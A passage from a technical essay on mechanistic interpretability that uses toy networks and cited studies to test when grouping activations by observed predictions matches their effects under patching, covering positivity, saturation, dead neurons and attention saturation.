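|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2/3 |
| a = 3 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 |

When the input is 2, the activation raises the score by 1 compared with a = 1, and the bypass lowers it by 1. On the other two inputs the bypass adds nothing, so setting a = 2 pushes the score over the threshold. A researcher who patched only a = 1, found no effect and applied that result to the whole observational class would be wrong about a = 2 on two of the three inputs.

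Changing the input distribution doesn't make the guarantee hold. As long as all three inputs have positive probability, a = 1 and a = 2 both predict T = 0 with certainty, but the probability that T = 1 is 0 after imposing a = 1 and γ(1) + γ(3) > 0 after imposing a = 2. In the reversed model in the proof above, by contrast, moving the confounder's probability from .457 to .5 was enough to break the tie.

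The violation doesn't depend on the exact weights either. The network has ten weights and biases, two for each of its three hidden units and four for the output. Every score in the table is at least 0.5 from the threshold. Changing all ten numbers by up to 0.02 each, in any direction, moves no score by more than 0.47, so all nine outputs stay the same. Every network in a small ten-dimensional box around the original therefore has this violation. Because the box has positive volume, the violation is not a measure-zero exception among networks of this shape.

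Violations can also occur without cancellation, which matters because networks that compute something in one place to cancel it in another may be rare. In the two-unit network from the bar-image comparison, the units copy the bits p and q, and the score is twice the second unit plus p from the bypass. A violation occurs when the target is whether the score exceeds 0.5, instead of the score itself. The activations (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) then all predict a yes, but imposing (0,1) always produces a yes, while imposing (1,0) produces one only half the time.

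This happens because either bit is enough for a yes. In the undisturbed (1,0) runs, p bypasses the component and determines the answer, while the activation is present but doesn't determine it. In the (0,1) runs, the activation determines the answer. Something similar can happen in any network with more than one route to the same output, and such redundancy is much more common than exact cancellation.

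### Combinations that never occur

Each row of the table has three entries, and undisturbed runs reveal one of them. The effect of an activation is an average over its whole row, so the observations fix only part of it. If P(i) is the share of inputs that produce i on their own, then

P(i) · P(T=1 | i) ≤ P(T=1 | do(i)) ≤ P(i) · P(T=1 | i) + 1 − P(i).

For a = 2, the range is 0 to 2/3, and the true effect is 2/3. For an activation that one input in a million produces, the range is nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1, so a tie between two such activations is almost no evidence that their effects are equal.

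Six of the nine entries never occur in undisturbed runs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill them in, and some network computes each. In 56 of these, a = 1 and a = 2 have different effects under almost every input distribution. The remaining eight include the simplest network, which has no bypass and outputs 1 when a exceeds 2.5. Imposing a = 2 in this network never gives T = 1, whereas in the original network it does so with probability 2/3. Any method that uses only undisturbed runs must return the same estimate for both networks, so it is off by at least 1/3 for one of them.

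More data of the same sort cannot improve on this. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) give the general result in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Among all the models that fit the observations, they find the two whose predictions about interventions differ most often. For any learning method, the worst-case error is at least half the rate at which those predictions differ. This bound depends on which configurations the data contain and doesn't fall to zero as the number of samples grows.

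Khanzadeh and colleagues illustrate this limit with images of three handwritten digits in which the ink colour follows the size of the digit, so that large digits are close to red and small ones close to green. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images make no errors on new images of the same kind. But when a single digit is edited, the networks disagree with the shape-based labels 26% of the time, because they have learned to use the colour. The same limit applies to an auditor who records how a trained network responds to such images. The researchers calculate that, whatever the auditor reports, it will be wrong by at least 0.16 in expected output probability for some network that fits the record.

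Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) define it as the assumption that every combination of confounder values found in a population has a non-zero probability of receiving an action. If doctors never give a drug to patients with kidney failure, their records can't show what the drug would do to such patients. A deterministic network is the extreme case, as if every patient had exactly one possible treatment.

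Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021), in *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*, study the version of the problem that best matches a network, in which the confounder is a function of the treatment. Their motivating case is genetics, where researchers calculate a person's ancestry from the same genetic variants whose effects they want to measure. In the three-input network, m is likewise a function of a. Puli and colleagues show why the data can't determine how much the treatment and the confounder each contribute to the outcome. If the outcome is the confounder plus an identical quantity computed from the treatment, any two weights on them that add up to 2 fit the data equally well. Similarly, the output of the two-unit network could take p from the bypass or from the first unit, and every run without an intervention would be the same. Patching the first unit has an effect only if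 the output takes p from that unit.

They also give a condition under which the estimate is still correct. Roughly, the outcome must use the confounder's value directly, without recomputing it from the treatment. The two-unit network satisfies this because its output doesn't depend on the first unit, which copies p. We can therefore predict the result of imposing (0,1) on an input with p = 1 from the undisturbed run with activation (1,1), which has the same p and the same second unit. Both runs score 3. Undisturbed runs are enough to calculate every effect in this network, but only if we already know that the output doesn't depend on the first unit, and we can't learn that causal fact from the runs alone.

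Choosing a bigger component tends to make the problem worse, and solves it only when the component cuts off every bypass. The more units a researcher includes, the more the activation reveals about the input, and the fewer inputs share it. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) describes a similar problem in studies that measure many causes at once in the hope of recovering a hidden confounder from them. According to the paper, whenever that recovery succeeds, positivity fails as the number of causes grows, because different values of the confounder then go with separate regions of the space of causes.

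This problem is familiar in causal discovery, the field that tries to infer from data which variables cause which. Chalupka and colleagues note a close connection between their theorem and *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are statistically independent only where the causal graph requires it. They took their method of proof from Christopher Meek's earlier result that almost all distributions compatible with a graph are faithful to it. But deterministic relations are a standard exception to faithfulness. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. If Y is a fixed function of X, then Y never varies once we know X, so Y and Z look independent given X even though Y causes Z. The chain describes a network if X is the input, Y the activation and Z the output. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery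 without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) concludes that only interventional data can identify a deterministic variable.

### Is determinism itself to blame?

The problem comes from the missing combinations rather than determinism itself, and some deterministic networks have no missing combinations. Two inputs count as different values of the confounder only if the network would respond differently to some imposed activation. Otherwise we can merge them. Suppose p and q are correlated bits, all four combinations of them occur, the component copies q, and the bypass carries p. The confounder is then p alone. For a given p, the activation can be 0 or 1, and the variation in q acts as noise. Every β is positive, so the theorem covers this network even though no step in it is random.

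The guarantee doesn't cover the three-input network even after merging. Inputs 1 and 3 have the same bypass value, so we can treat them as one, but a = 2 still occurs only with m = 1 and the other activations only with m = 0.

Merging bypass states also seems unlikely to make the guarantee cover an attention head in a transformer. The head computes its output from the running totals at various positions in the text, and those totals also continue past the head. The full state of the bypass therefore determines the head's output, so each bypass state occurs with only one activation. Merging states can help only to the extent that later layers ignore the differences between them.

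### Are the missing combinations a fair test?

One could argue instead that the problem lies in patching. The three-input network never produces a = 2 with m = 0 on its own, so the effect of 2/3 may be an artefact of patching, and the observational partition may be correct in grouping a = 1 with a = 2.

There is good evidence that patching often creates unnatural states. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that it must do so in a simple setting. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, and two of them lie at (r, 0) and (0, r). A patch that takes its first coordinate from the first point and its second from the other lands at (r, r), about 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. Given enough patches, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides line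 up with the coordinate axes. The researchers also tested three common methods on real models, and in each case the modified activations lay further from the natural ones than natural samples lay from each other.

Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later layers don't respond to it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that stay dormant on natural inputs. They add that the harm depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. For a claim about how the three-input network handles its ordinary inputs, the patched runs with a = 2 are misleading, because a = 2 never leads to T = 1 on those inputs.

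Someone who only wants to know about ordinary runs can use the observational partition and doesn't need the theorem. The causal partition matters to people who plan to change activations, for instance to suppress a behaviour, and their changes will create the unusual combinations. Restricting the definition of do(i) to natural combinations would make the theorem trivial. Imposing i would then mean averaging over the inputs that already produce i, which gives P(T | i), so the two partitions would be identical by definition.

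### How the bypass and the target decide the case

The two partitions agree if the component is a whole layer and nothing bypasses it, as in the running example in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. Patching only some units of a layer doesn't meet this condition, because the other units form a bypass.

The agreement covers only activations that actually occur. This is a serious limit, because researchers often *steer* a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which can produce values that no input would. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines this problem for features found by sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands of candidates. The paper considers one layer's activations at every text position except the first, whose contribution is constant, so there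 is effectively no bypass. Even then, observation does not determine the effect of steering.

Their proof changes the network where nobody has looked. Let F(x) be the output for activation x, let x₁ be an observed activation, and let ζ be a vector at right angles to every difference between observed activations. The function

F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

gives the same output as F for every observed activation, since the added term is zero there. Steering by a vector u, however, now has an effect that is larger by u · ζ. If u points even slightly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary, some choice of ζ makes the effect any number we like, positive or negative.

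In Guo and colleagues' evaluation data, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the observed activations varied in at most ten directions. For the median steering vector, close to 100% of its length lay outside those directions. They point out that a small sample has few directions even if the full population has many, so more prompts would narrow the gap. The result also assumes that any linear term could be part of the network. Anyone with access to the weights can rule out most of these terms by computing gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activation, but this uses information beyond the recorded activations and outputs.

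If a network has a bypass and its target is a real number that differs for every input, each activation has its own observational class. The theorem's conclusion then holds but, as with the Auxiliary Theorem, does not reduce the number of experiments needed.

The three-input network falls into this category if we take its score as the target. The undisturbed scores are 0, 0 and 2, which still include a tie, but this tie depends on special weights. Raising the output's weight on a from 1 to 1.01 changes the scores to 0.01, 0.02 and 2.03. The threshold made the violation robust by turning two nearly equal scores into exactly equal outputs.

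A researcher who saw scores of 0.01 and 0.02 would probably group them, and then the violation returns. Imposing a = 1 gives an average score of about −0.32, and imposing a = 2 gives about 0.69. The theorem covers only exact ties, so its guarantee does not apply to clusters of activations with similar predictions. With real-valued outputs, such clustering is the only way to get classes of a useful size.

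Robust violations occur when there is a bypass and the target has few values. A rough count suggests that they arise easily. Suppose there are n inputs, each with its own activation, and a fair coin decides the output for each of the n² combinations of input and activation. Any two activations tie with probability ½. Under almost every input distribution, two tied activations have equal effects only if their rows in the table of outputs are identical, which has probability 1 in 2ⁿ. With ten inputs, an average of 1,023 out of 1,024 ties are violations.

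The count treats a network's responses as coin tosses, but a trained network may well respond to similar activations in similar ways. The count shows only that determinism does not favour harmless ties. Some ties are harmless. For example, if the output does not depend on the component at all, all the component's activations have the same effect, so the causal partition is a coarsening of any observational partition.

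For a language model, which of these last two cases applies depends on the target the researcher chooses. If T is a token sampled from the model's output, P(T | i) is a long list of probabilities, and exact ties hardly ever occur. If T is the model's most likely token, or its answer to a yes-or-no question, there are huge numbers of ties. The second choice gives the small number of classes that makes the theorem attractive, but it also exposes the researcher to violations.

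This problem can be hard to detect even when it is known to be possible. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks, each with a unit that appeared to represent one digit and determine which other digit the network would read. The decision actually went through a separate bypass, which always agreed with the unit on the observed images. They then ran a procedure that keeps a set of candidate explanations and intervenes only where the candidates disagree. All the candidates included the assumption that the unit mattered, so the procedure did not choose interventions to test that assumption. When the procedure could set the unit and make fairly large changes, 97% of its runs ended with a wrong certificate. Twenty further interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the wrong certificates.

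### What noise would change

The theorem requires every activation to occur with every input, and we can make a network meet this requirement by adding noise. Suppose that with probability e, the three-input network replaces its activation with one drawn uniformly from 1, 2 and 3. Each input then produces its usual activation with probability 1 − 2e/3 and each of the other two with probability e/3, so all the β's are positive.

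The tie breaks at once. An observed a = 2 comes from input 1 or 3 with probability 2e/3, and in those cases the output is 1, so

P(T=1 | a=2) = 2e/3.

For a = 1 the probability is still 0, so the two activations belong to different observational classes however small e is, and the violation disappears.

When e is small, the difference takes many observations to detect. If e is 0.01, T = 1 follows about one in 150 observations of a = 2, and a researcher needs about 450 such observations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Because a = 2 occurs in a third of the runs, this takes about 1,350 runs. If e is 0.0001, the researcher needs about 45,000 observations of a = 2. Until T = 1 first appears, the data look exactly like those from a deterministic network, and the researcher will put a = 1 and a = 2 in the same class. "Measure zero" rules out exact ties but sets no lower limit on how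 close two predictions can be.

The noise also has to make the activation vary when the input is fixed. Many language models choose each token at random from their output probabilities, but this happens after the activation is computed, so it changes the α's and leaves every β at 0 or 1. A chosen token does affect later activations, but only by becoming part of the input, which still fixes them. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does act on activations, but developers normally turn it off when the model is in use.

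Noise that replaces an activation without regard to the input is random patching. In about three of 450 observations of a = 2, the noise has put that activation on an input that would not normally produce it. All the evidence that distinguishes a = 2 from a = 1 comes from those three runs. A researcher who imposed a = 2 on three random inputs would have a 96% chance of seeing T = 1.

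## What do saturating nonlinearities do to the two partitions?

The threshold that made the three-input network's violation robust is an extreme case of *saturation*, where a function's output is constant or nearly constant over a range of inputs. Many functions in networks saturate. The ReLU outputs zero for every negative number. The *sigmoid*, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), levels off at 0 when z is very negative and at 1 when z is very positive. *Softmax*, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, levels off once one score is far above the rest.

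Saturation can merge activations in the causal partition, which is consistent with the theorem, or in the observational partition, which can create violations. The outcome depends largely on whether the saturating function receives the chosen activation alone or combined with information from the bypass.

### Where the bypass joins

Suppose the activation a affects the rest of the network only through relu(a). Then a = −1 and a = −2 give the same output on every input, so they have the same effect. In Chalupka's notation, α(h, −1) = α(h, −2) for every h, which is how causal classes arise under the corrected theorem.

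Activations in the same flat region can stay in separate observational classes. Let p be a fair bit, let a be −1 when p = 0 and −2 when p = 1, and let the output be relu(a) + p. If we observe a = −1, the output is 0, and if we observe a = −2, it is 1. If we instead set a to either value, the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The causal partition therefore has one cell and the observational partition has two, as the theorem allows. Two activations in the same flat region can never form a violation here because they share a causal class.

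Suppose the network combines the activation and the bypass into a score, and a saturating function turns the score into the target. Both partitions are then at least as coarse as they would be if the score were the target, but one may coarsen more than the other. P(T | i) depends only on the scores of unpatched runs. If those scores all lie in the function's flat region, the observational partition has a single cell. Patched runs can still produce scores outside that region, so the causal partition may keep several cells.

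Late saturation can collapse the observational partition without collapsing the causal one, but it can't collapse the causal partition alone. The undisturbed runs with activation i are among the runs that make up do(i), so if every patched score stays in the flat region, every undisturbed score does too.

In a transformer, a *feedforward block* (a layer of neurons that processes each position separately) follows an attention head and takes the whole running total as input, so even the nonlinearity immediately after the head acts on a mixture of the head's output and the bypass. If a researcher instead chooses the input to one neuron's nonlinearity as the component, only that nonlinearity uses it, so every value in the flat region has exactly the same effect.

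### A neuron that never fires

A single ReLU neuron can produce a violation. Its input is a pair of bits (a, b) that takes the values (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) with equal probability and is never (1,1). The chosen component carries a, the bypass carries b, and the output is T = relu(a + b − 1.5), so the neuron fires only when both bits are 1.

| a | b | Occurs undisturbed? | a + b − 1.5 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
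| 0 | 0 | Yes | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

T is always 0 in the data, so a = 0 and a = 1 share an observational class. If we impose a = 1 on a random input, b is 1 a third of the time. T is 0.5 in those cases and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1/6. Imposing a = 0 always gives T = 0. The pair therefore violates the coarsening, because the two values share an observational class but have different effects on T.

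The violation doesn't require special weights. If the output is relu(ua + vb − d), it occurs whenever u and v are each less than d but their sum is greater than d. Starting from u = v = 1 and d = 1.5, we can change all three numbers by up to 0.16 in any direction and these inequalities still hold. If we draw the three numbers independently from a standard normal distribution, the two activations tie in 29% of networks, and the tie is a violation in 1.5% of networks, or about one tie in 20.

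That is far better than the 1,023 in 1,024 from the coin-toss count. A neuron that adds up its inputs responds much more regularly than a table of coin tosses, and most of its ties arise because it would not fire on (1,1) either, but an event with probability 1.5% still does not have measure zero.

Okamoto's lemma can't rule out these ties because the ReLU is not a polynomial. The lemma extends to *real-analytic* functions, which equal their own power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to prove a result about transformers with smooth nonlinearities. The ReLU is zero on half the number line but not everywhere, so it isn't real-analytic. Its zero region has positive measure, and so does the set of weights that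 produce the tie.

### Smooth functions leave near ties

GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in language models. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and SiLU multiplies z by its sigmoid. Both are close to the ReLU when z is far from zero, but neither is exactly flat over any interval. The next table gives the mean output of the neuron above when each replaces the ReLU.

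| Nonlinearity | Observing a = 0 | Observing a = 1 | Imposing a = 0 | Imposing a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | .167 |
| GELU | −.127 | −.154 | −.118 | .012 |
| SiLU | −.231 | −.189 | −.245 | −.022 |

With GELU, the two observed means differ by about 0.03 and the two imposed means by about 0.13. The activations now belong to different observational classes, so the violation is gone.

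The observed difference doesn't reliably indicate the effect, though. With GELU, observing a = 1 predicts a lower output than observing a = 0, yet setting a = 1 raises the output. With SiLU, the two differences have the same sign. This depends only on the shape of each curve below zero. GELU reaches its lowest point near z = −0.75 and SiLU near −1.28, so GELU is lower at −0.5 than at −1.5, while SiLU is higher.

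Smoothness makes exact ties rare, but larger weights can still bring predictions too close together to distinguish in practice. Multiplying the score by ten before the GELU and dividing the result by ten leaves the observed means about 0.00000007 apart, while the imposed means still differ by 1/6. A researcher who groups activations with similar predictions will then merge a = 0 with a = 1.

### Outputs and attention weights that level off

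A language model computes a score for each token, called a *logit*, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The token with the highest logit is the *argmax*, however small its lead. The argmax is therefore flat almost everywhere, and the many inputs that share an argmax still share one after small changes to the weights.

When the target is a sampled token, different observations can still give nearly equal predictions. For the same two bits, let T = 1 with probability sigmoid(20(a + b − 1.5)). The sigmoid's input is −30 or −10 in undisturbed runs. The probability that T = 1 is about 0.000023 if we observe a = 0 and 0.000045 if we observe a = 1. It is about 0.000015 if we impose a = 0 and 0.333 if we impose a = 1.

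Telling the two predictions apart from sampled outcomes takes about half a million observations of each activation, the number at which the expected difference reaches two standard errors. Ten patched runs with a = 1 have a 98% chance of producing T = 1 at least once.

A researcher with access to the network can read the probabilities directly and avoid sampling noise, but still has to decide whether 0.000023 and 0.000045 count as equal. The researcher can instead use the sigmoid's input as the target, which removes the saturation. Its mean is −20 when a = 0 and −10 when a = 1, so the two activations are easy to separate. But in a large network, a real-valued target like this again puts nearly every activation in its own class.

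Attention heads also use softmax. A head compares a *query* computed at one position with a *key* from each position it can attend to, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. With two positions and a score gap of 10, the head puts 99.995% of its weight on the higher-scoring one. Doubling the gap changes the weights by less than 0.005 percentage points, but reversing it makes the head copy from the other position.

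The gap depends on the activations at the query's position and at the keys' positions. If a researcher patches the activation from which the head computes its query, the keys are part of the bypass, so the softmax is applied to scores that combine a query from one text with keys from another. The gap may be large on every ordinary input and still reverse for such a combination. The head's output would then change abruptly, even though it had been insensitive in the data.

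### Stable regions in trained language models

Whole language models show flat regions too. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at each prompt's last position. For each pair, they patched 50 evenly spaced mixtures of the two activations into a run on the first prompt and measured how far the model's final vector moved.

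In trained models the output typically stayed almost constant, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed almost constant again, whereas in untrained models it changed at a nearly steady rate. The jump grew sharper with training and model size. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. A path between two dissimilar prompts usually crossed one boundary between flat regions, while hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer switched between positive and negative inputs. The flat regions are therefore much larger than the regions in which no neuron switches.

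For a given prompt, activations in the same region have nearly the same effect. The causal partition depends on effects across all contexts, but these experiments held the context fixed along each path. Patching changes only the last position, so the earlier tokens are the bypass.

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the flat stretches in one older model, GPT-2 Large, to the feedforward blocks. They built up layer by layer and disappeared when the researchers froze the feedforward outputs at their average over the path. Freezing the attention outputs made little difference. Softmax could have produced the flat stretches, as the researchers explain in a reply to a reader, but in this model it didn't.

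Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) find flat regions in current models and examine their shape in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. In six models, including Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they rotated activations at an early layer and measured the rotation needed for the response near the output to cross a threshold. Some rotations were towards a meaningful direction, such as the average difference between prompts with "he" and matching prompts with "she", and others were towards a mixture of two such directions.

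Suppose each direction is rescaled by its own threshold. If only the size of a change then mattered, the thresholds for mixtures of two directions would trace a circle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the curve xᵖ + yᵖ = 1, where p = 2 gives a circle and larger values bulge towards a square. In Gemma-2-9B, the average p was 2.42 for meaningful directions and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control direction. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture has to go about 6% further than it would on a circle, so the networks are slightly more tolerant of mixtures than of changes along a single meaningful direction. The researchers take this as evidence that networks suppress noise while preserving features, although they acknowledge that flat regions could reflect a more general robustness.

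It is less clear how far this saturation merges activations that actually occur. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) passed circles of activations through several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Where points on a circle came out close together, the layers had compressed that part of the space. Activations from real text sat in compressed regions, which the paper calls *basins*, and a strongly stretched region, or barrier, usually separated two randomly chosen activations. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance generally shared a basin. The height of the barrier between two activations distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model.

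So the layers mostly compress the space around each natural activation, and many of the points they merge with it never occur in ordinary text. Merging those points doesn't reduce the number of experiments, because a researcher only needs to group activations that occur. Closely related activations may still share a region. In the smallest Qwen2 model, Janiak and colleagues found no sharp jump between prompts that differed only in using "mist" or "dust", and they think such prompts probably lie in one region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, and they suggest this may be because those models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

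Finlayson and colleagues also have some evidence about the bypass. In several experiments they removed all the text except the marker that opens a sequence, and activation length grew in a similar pattern around natural activations with or without that text. This suggests that the basins depend more on the activation than on its context, which would make this saturation the harmless kind. But they compared the lengths of the vectors, not the model's answers.

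The basins do affect the model's answers. When the researchers steered Llama from English towards Chinese, they set the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On English web text, 6.6% of the top tokens were then clearly not Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength and 3.9% when the best strength for each token was chosen with knowledge of the outcome. In another Llama model, moving the first token of an answer into a "refusal" basin was enough to make the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

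### Silent neurons

The neuron in the two-bit example never fires on its own data, and real networks have many like it. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for such "dead" neurons in OPT, an older family of ReLU models. They ran models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, court documents and other text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never fired. Dead neurons were more common in larger models, and nearly all of them were in the first half of the network.

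Voita and colleagues point out that a silent neuron may be unable to fire or may respond to something too rare to have appeared. A neuron that fires once in ten million tokens would have about a 14% chance of staying silent through 20 million, if its firings were independent. The two-bit example adds a third possibility, a neuron that a patch would activate but no ordinary text would. Only this third kind is a danger to someone who plans to patch the network and has relied on observational classes. Counting silent neurons on ordinary text can't show how many are of this kind.

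According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced the plain ReLU in current models, and the most widely used is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU neuron computes two numbers from the running total, u and g, and outputs u × SiLU(g). When g is −10, SiLU(g) is about −0.0005, so raising u from 1 to 2 hardly changes the output. When g is 2, the same change in u raises the output by 1.76. The gate therefore hides differences in u only while it is closed, and a patch elsewhere in the running total can open it.

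These neurons almost never output exactly zero, so in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many of their outputs could be treated as zero. For each input, they kept the largest values in a feedforward block and set the rest to zero. They then found the highest share of zeros at which the model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy. In Gemma 3, a larger share of the neuron outputs could be zeroed than of any other vector they tested. Across the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the share that could be zeroed tended to rise with model size. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradual refinement instead of one token at a time, the share for neuron outputs averaged 68% and ranged from 51% to 83% across tasks.

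Near-saturation is therefore common without the ReLU. The result is weaker evidence about the causal partition, because setting each small value to zero on the input that produced it does not show whether the same value would matter on a random input. Accuracy can also stay the same while many output probabilities change.

### Saturated attention

Saturation can also grow during training. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) define a *saturated network* as the limit a network approaches as one multiplies all its parameters by an ever larger constant. In this limit, smooth steps become sharp, and attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, split equally among ties. Scaling the GELU neuron tenfold moves it a small way toward this limit.

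"Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training" examines 104 checkpoints from the training of T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters. The overall size of the model's parameters grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The paper also proves that a network approaches its saturated version if all its parameters grow without limit at the same rate. To test how close trained models had come, it multiplies their parameters by 1,000 and compares the internal vectors before and after. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, was at least 0.9 in the final layers of T5 and XLNet and 0.65 in RoBERTa's. For randomly initialized models other than T5, it was about 0. Much smaller models trained for the paper reached 1.00.

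A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so the large models were only partly saturated. Once saturated, most attention heads in one set of the small models attended either to about one position or evenly to the whole text.

Training may push softmax towards the first of these patterns even when the task doesn't require it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analyse a simplified attention head, a matrix of values multiplied by softmax weights. They prove that training with a classification loss drives one position's weight towards 1 and all the others towards 0. A position with a slight early advantage receives more weight, so its value changes faster, and the advantage grows. When the head has to match a fixed target vector instead, the weights usually stop short of that extreme.

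The proof covers an idealized form of training in which the gradient always points along one direction, and Varre and colleagues say it may not apply directly in practice. They also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched training, one using softmax and the other using separate sigmoids. Attention was considerably more concentrated in the softmax model.

Some attention heads in current models are almost fully saturated. *Entropy* measures how widely a head spreads its attention, and it is zero when a single token gets all of it. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes "rigid" heads, whose entropy stays below about 0.00001 for every query, from heads whose entropy varies. For each query, a rigid head gives less than a millionth of its attention to all tokens other than the top one combined.

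Much of this concentration falls on the first token in the text, which is often an *attention sink*, a token that heads attend to by default. For an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average entropy of 1.21 over all tokens and 2.61 without the first. Attention to the rest of the text is therefore much less concentrated than the overall figure suggests.

A head that always attends to the same opening token produces nearly the same output on every input, so neither partition has many distinct activations to separate. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off individual heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Switching off the heads most fixed on the first token had little effect on accuracy in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, switching off a head imposes only one value, and a vector from a different head or a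 different text could still have a large effect in the same place.

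## Are measure-zero exceptions rare in trained networks?

Some of the violations described so far fill a positive volume of weight space, so they can't be dismissed as measure-zero exceptions. Others need an exact equality. In a smooth network whose target is a sampled token, two activations generally tie only if the weights satisfy some equation, and the set of weights that do so has measure zero. Final weights drawn at random from a box would therefore have probability zero of producing such a tie, but developers train networks, and training could favour the exceptions.

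### What a measure-zero argument licenses

The coarsening proof follows an earlier one about faithfulness, the assumption that variables have no independences beyond those the causal graph requires. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives the example of an open window in a heated room. Cold air comes in, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the temperature stays the same. The window affects the temperature along two paths whose effects cancel, so the window and the temperature look unrelated.

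In a linear version, let x be the effect of the window on the heating, y the effect of the heating on the temperature, and z the direct effect of the cold air on the temperature. The total effect is xy + z, which is zero only when z = −xy. The possible triples (x, y, z) fill a three-dimensional space, and the triples whose effects cancel form a surface with no volume.

Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved the general result for discrete variables. Any independence is a polynomial equation in the model's probabilities. If the graph does not require the independence, at least one distribution on that graph violates the equation. Okamoto's lemma, also used in the coarsening proof, then implies that the unfaithful distributions have measure zero.

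In Meek's formulation, if the parameters are drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of an unfaithful model is zero. The argument gives no reason to think that parameters in nature arise this way, and Meek himself was cautious about its use. He wrote that its implications for learning from data were less clear, and that the interesting problems there involve *near* violations.

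Boeken and colleagues extend the result beyond Meek's discrete case, using a second notion of rarity. They prove that the faithful models form an open and dense set for any causal graph. Open means that a small enough change leaves a faithful model faithful, and dense means that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful model faithful. A set can be rare under one notion but not the other, so "almost all" depends on the choice of measure or topology. For example, Boeken and colleagues mention a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that is nowhere dense, and so negligible in the second sense, but has a total length of one half.

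A related result is that, among discrete causal models, those in which observations determine the effects of all interventions are also a measure-zero exception. This is consistent with the coarsening theorem, which guarantees only a grouping of states, so experiments are still needed to find the effects.

### Systems that end up balanced

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects that the causal systems we encounter aren't drawn at random. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people use them all the time. Some systems survive, and interest scientists, because their parameters balance.

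Her main example is the sea slug. Species that live in estuaries face large swings in salinity, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells work together to keep the salt inside nearly constant. Outside salinity affects the inside in several ways, but over the slug's normal range the two are statistically independent. Slugs with badly matched pumps died, so evolution concentrated the parameters around the balanced values. A biologist who had only the statistics would conclude that outside salinity had no effect.

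Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover had made a similar objection about policy. Weinberger (2017) retells a version of it in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*. A city improves its roads, which makes people drive faster and would cause more deaths. To prevent this, the city hires just enough police officers to cancel the increase. The better roads then appear to have no effect on deaths, but the cancellation is not a coincidence because the city planned it.

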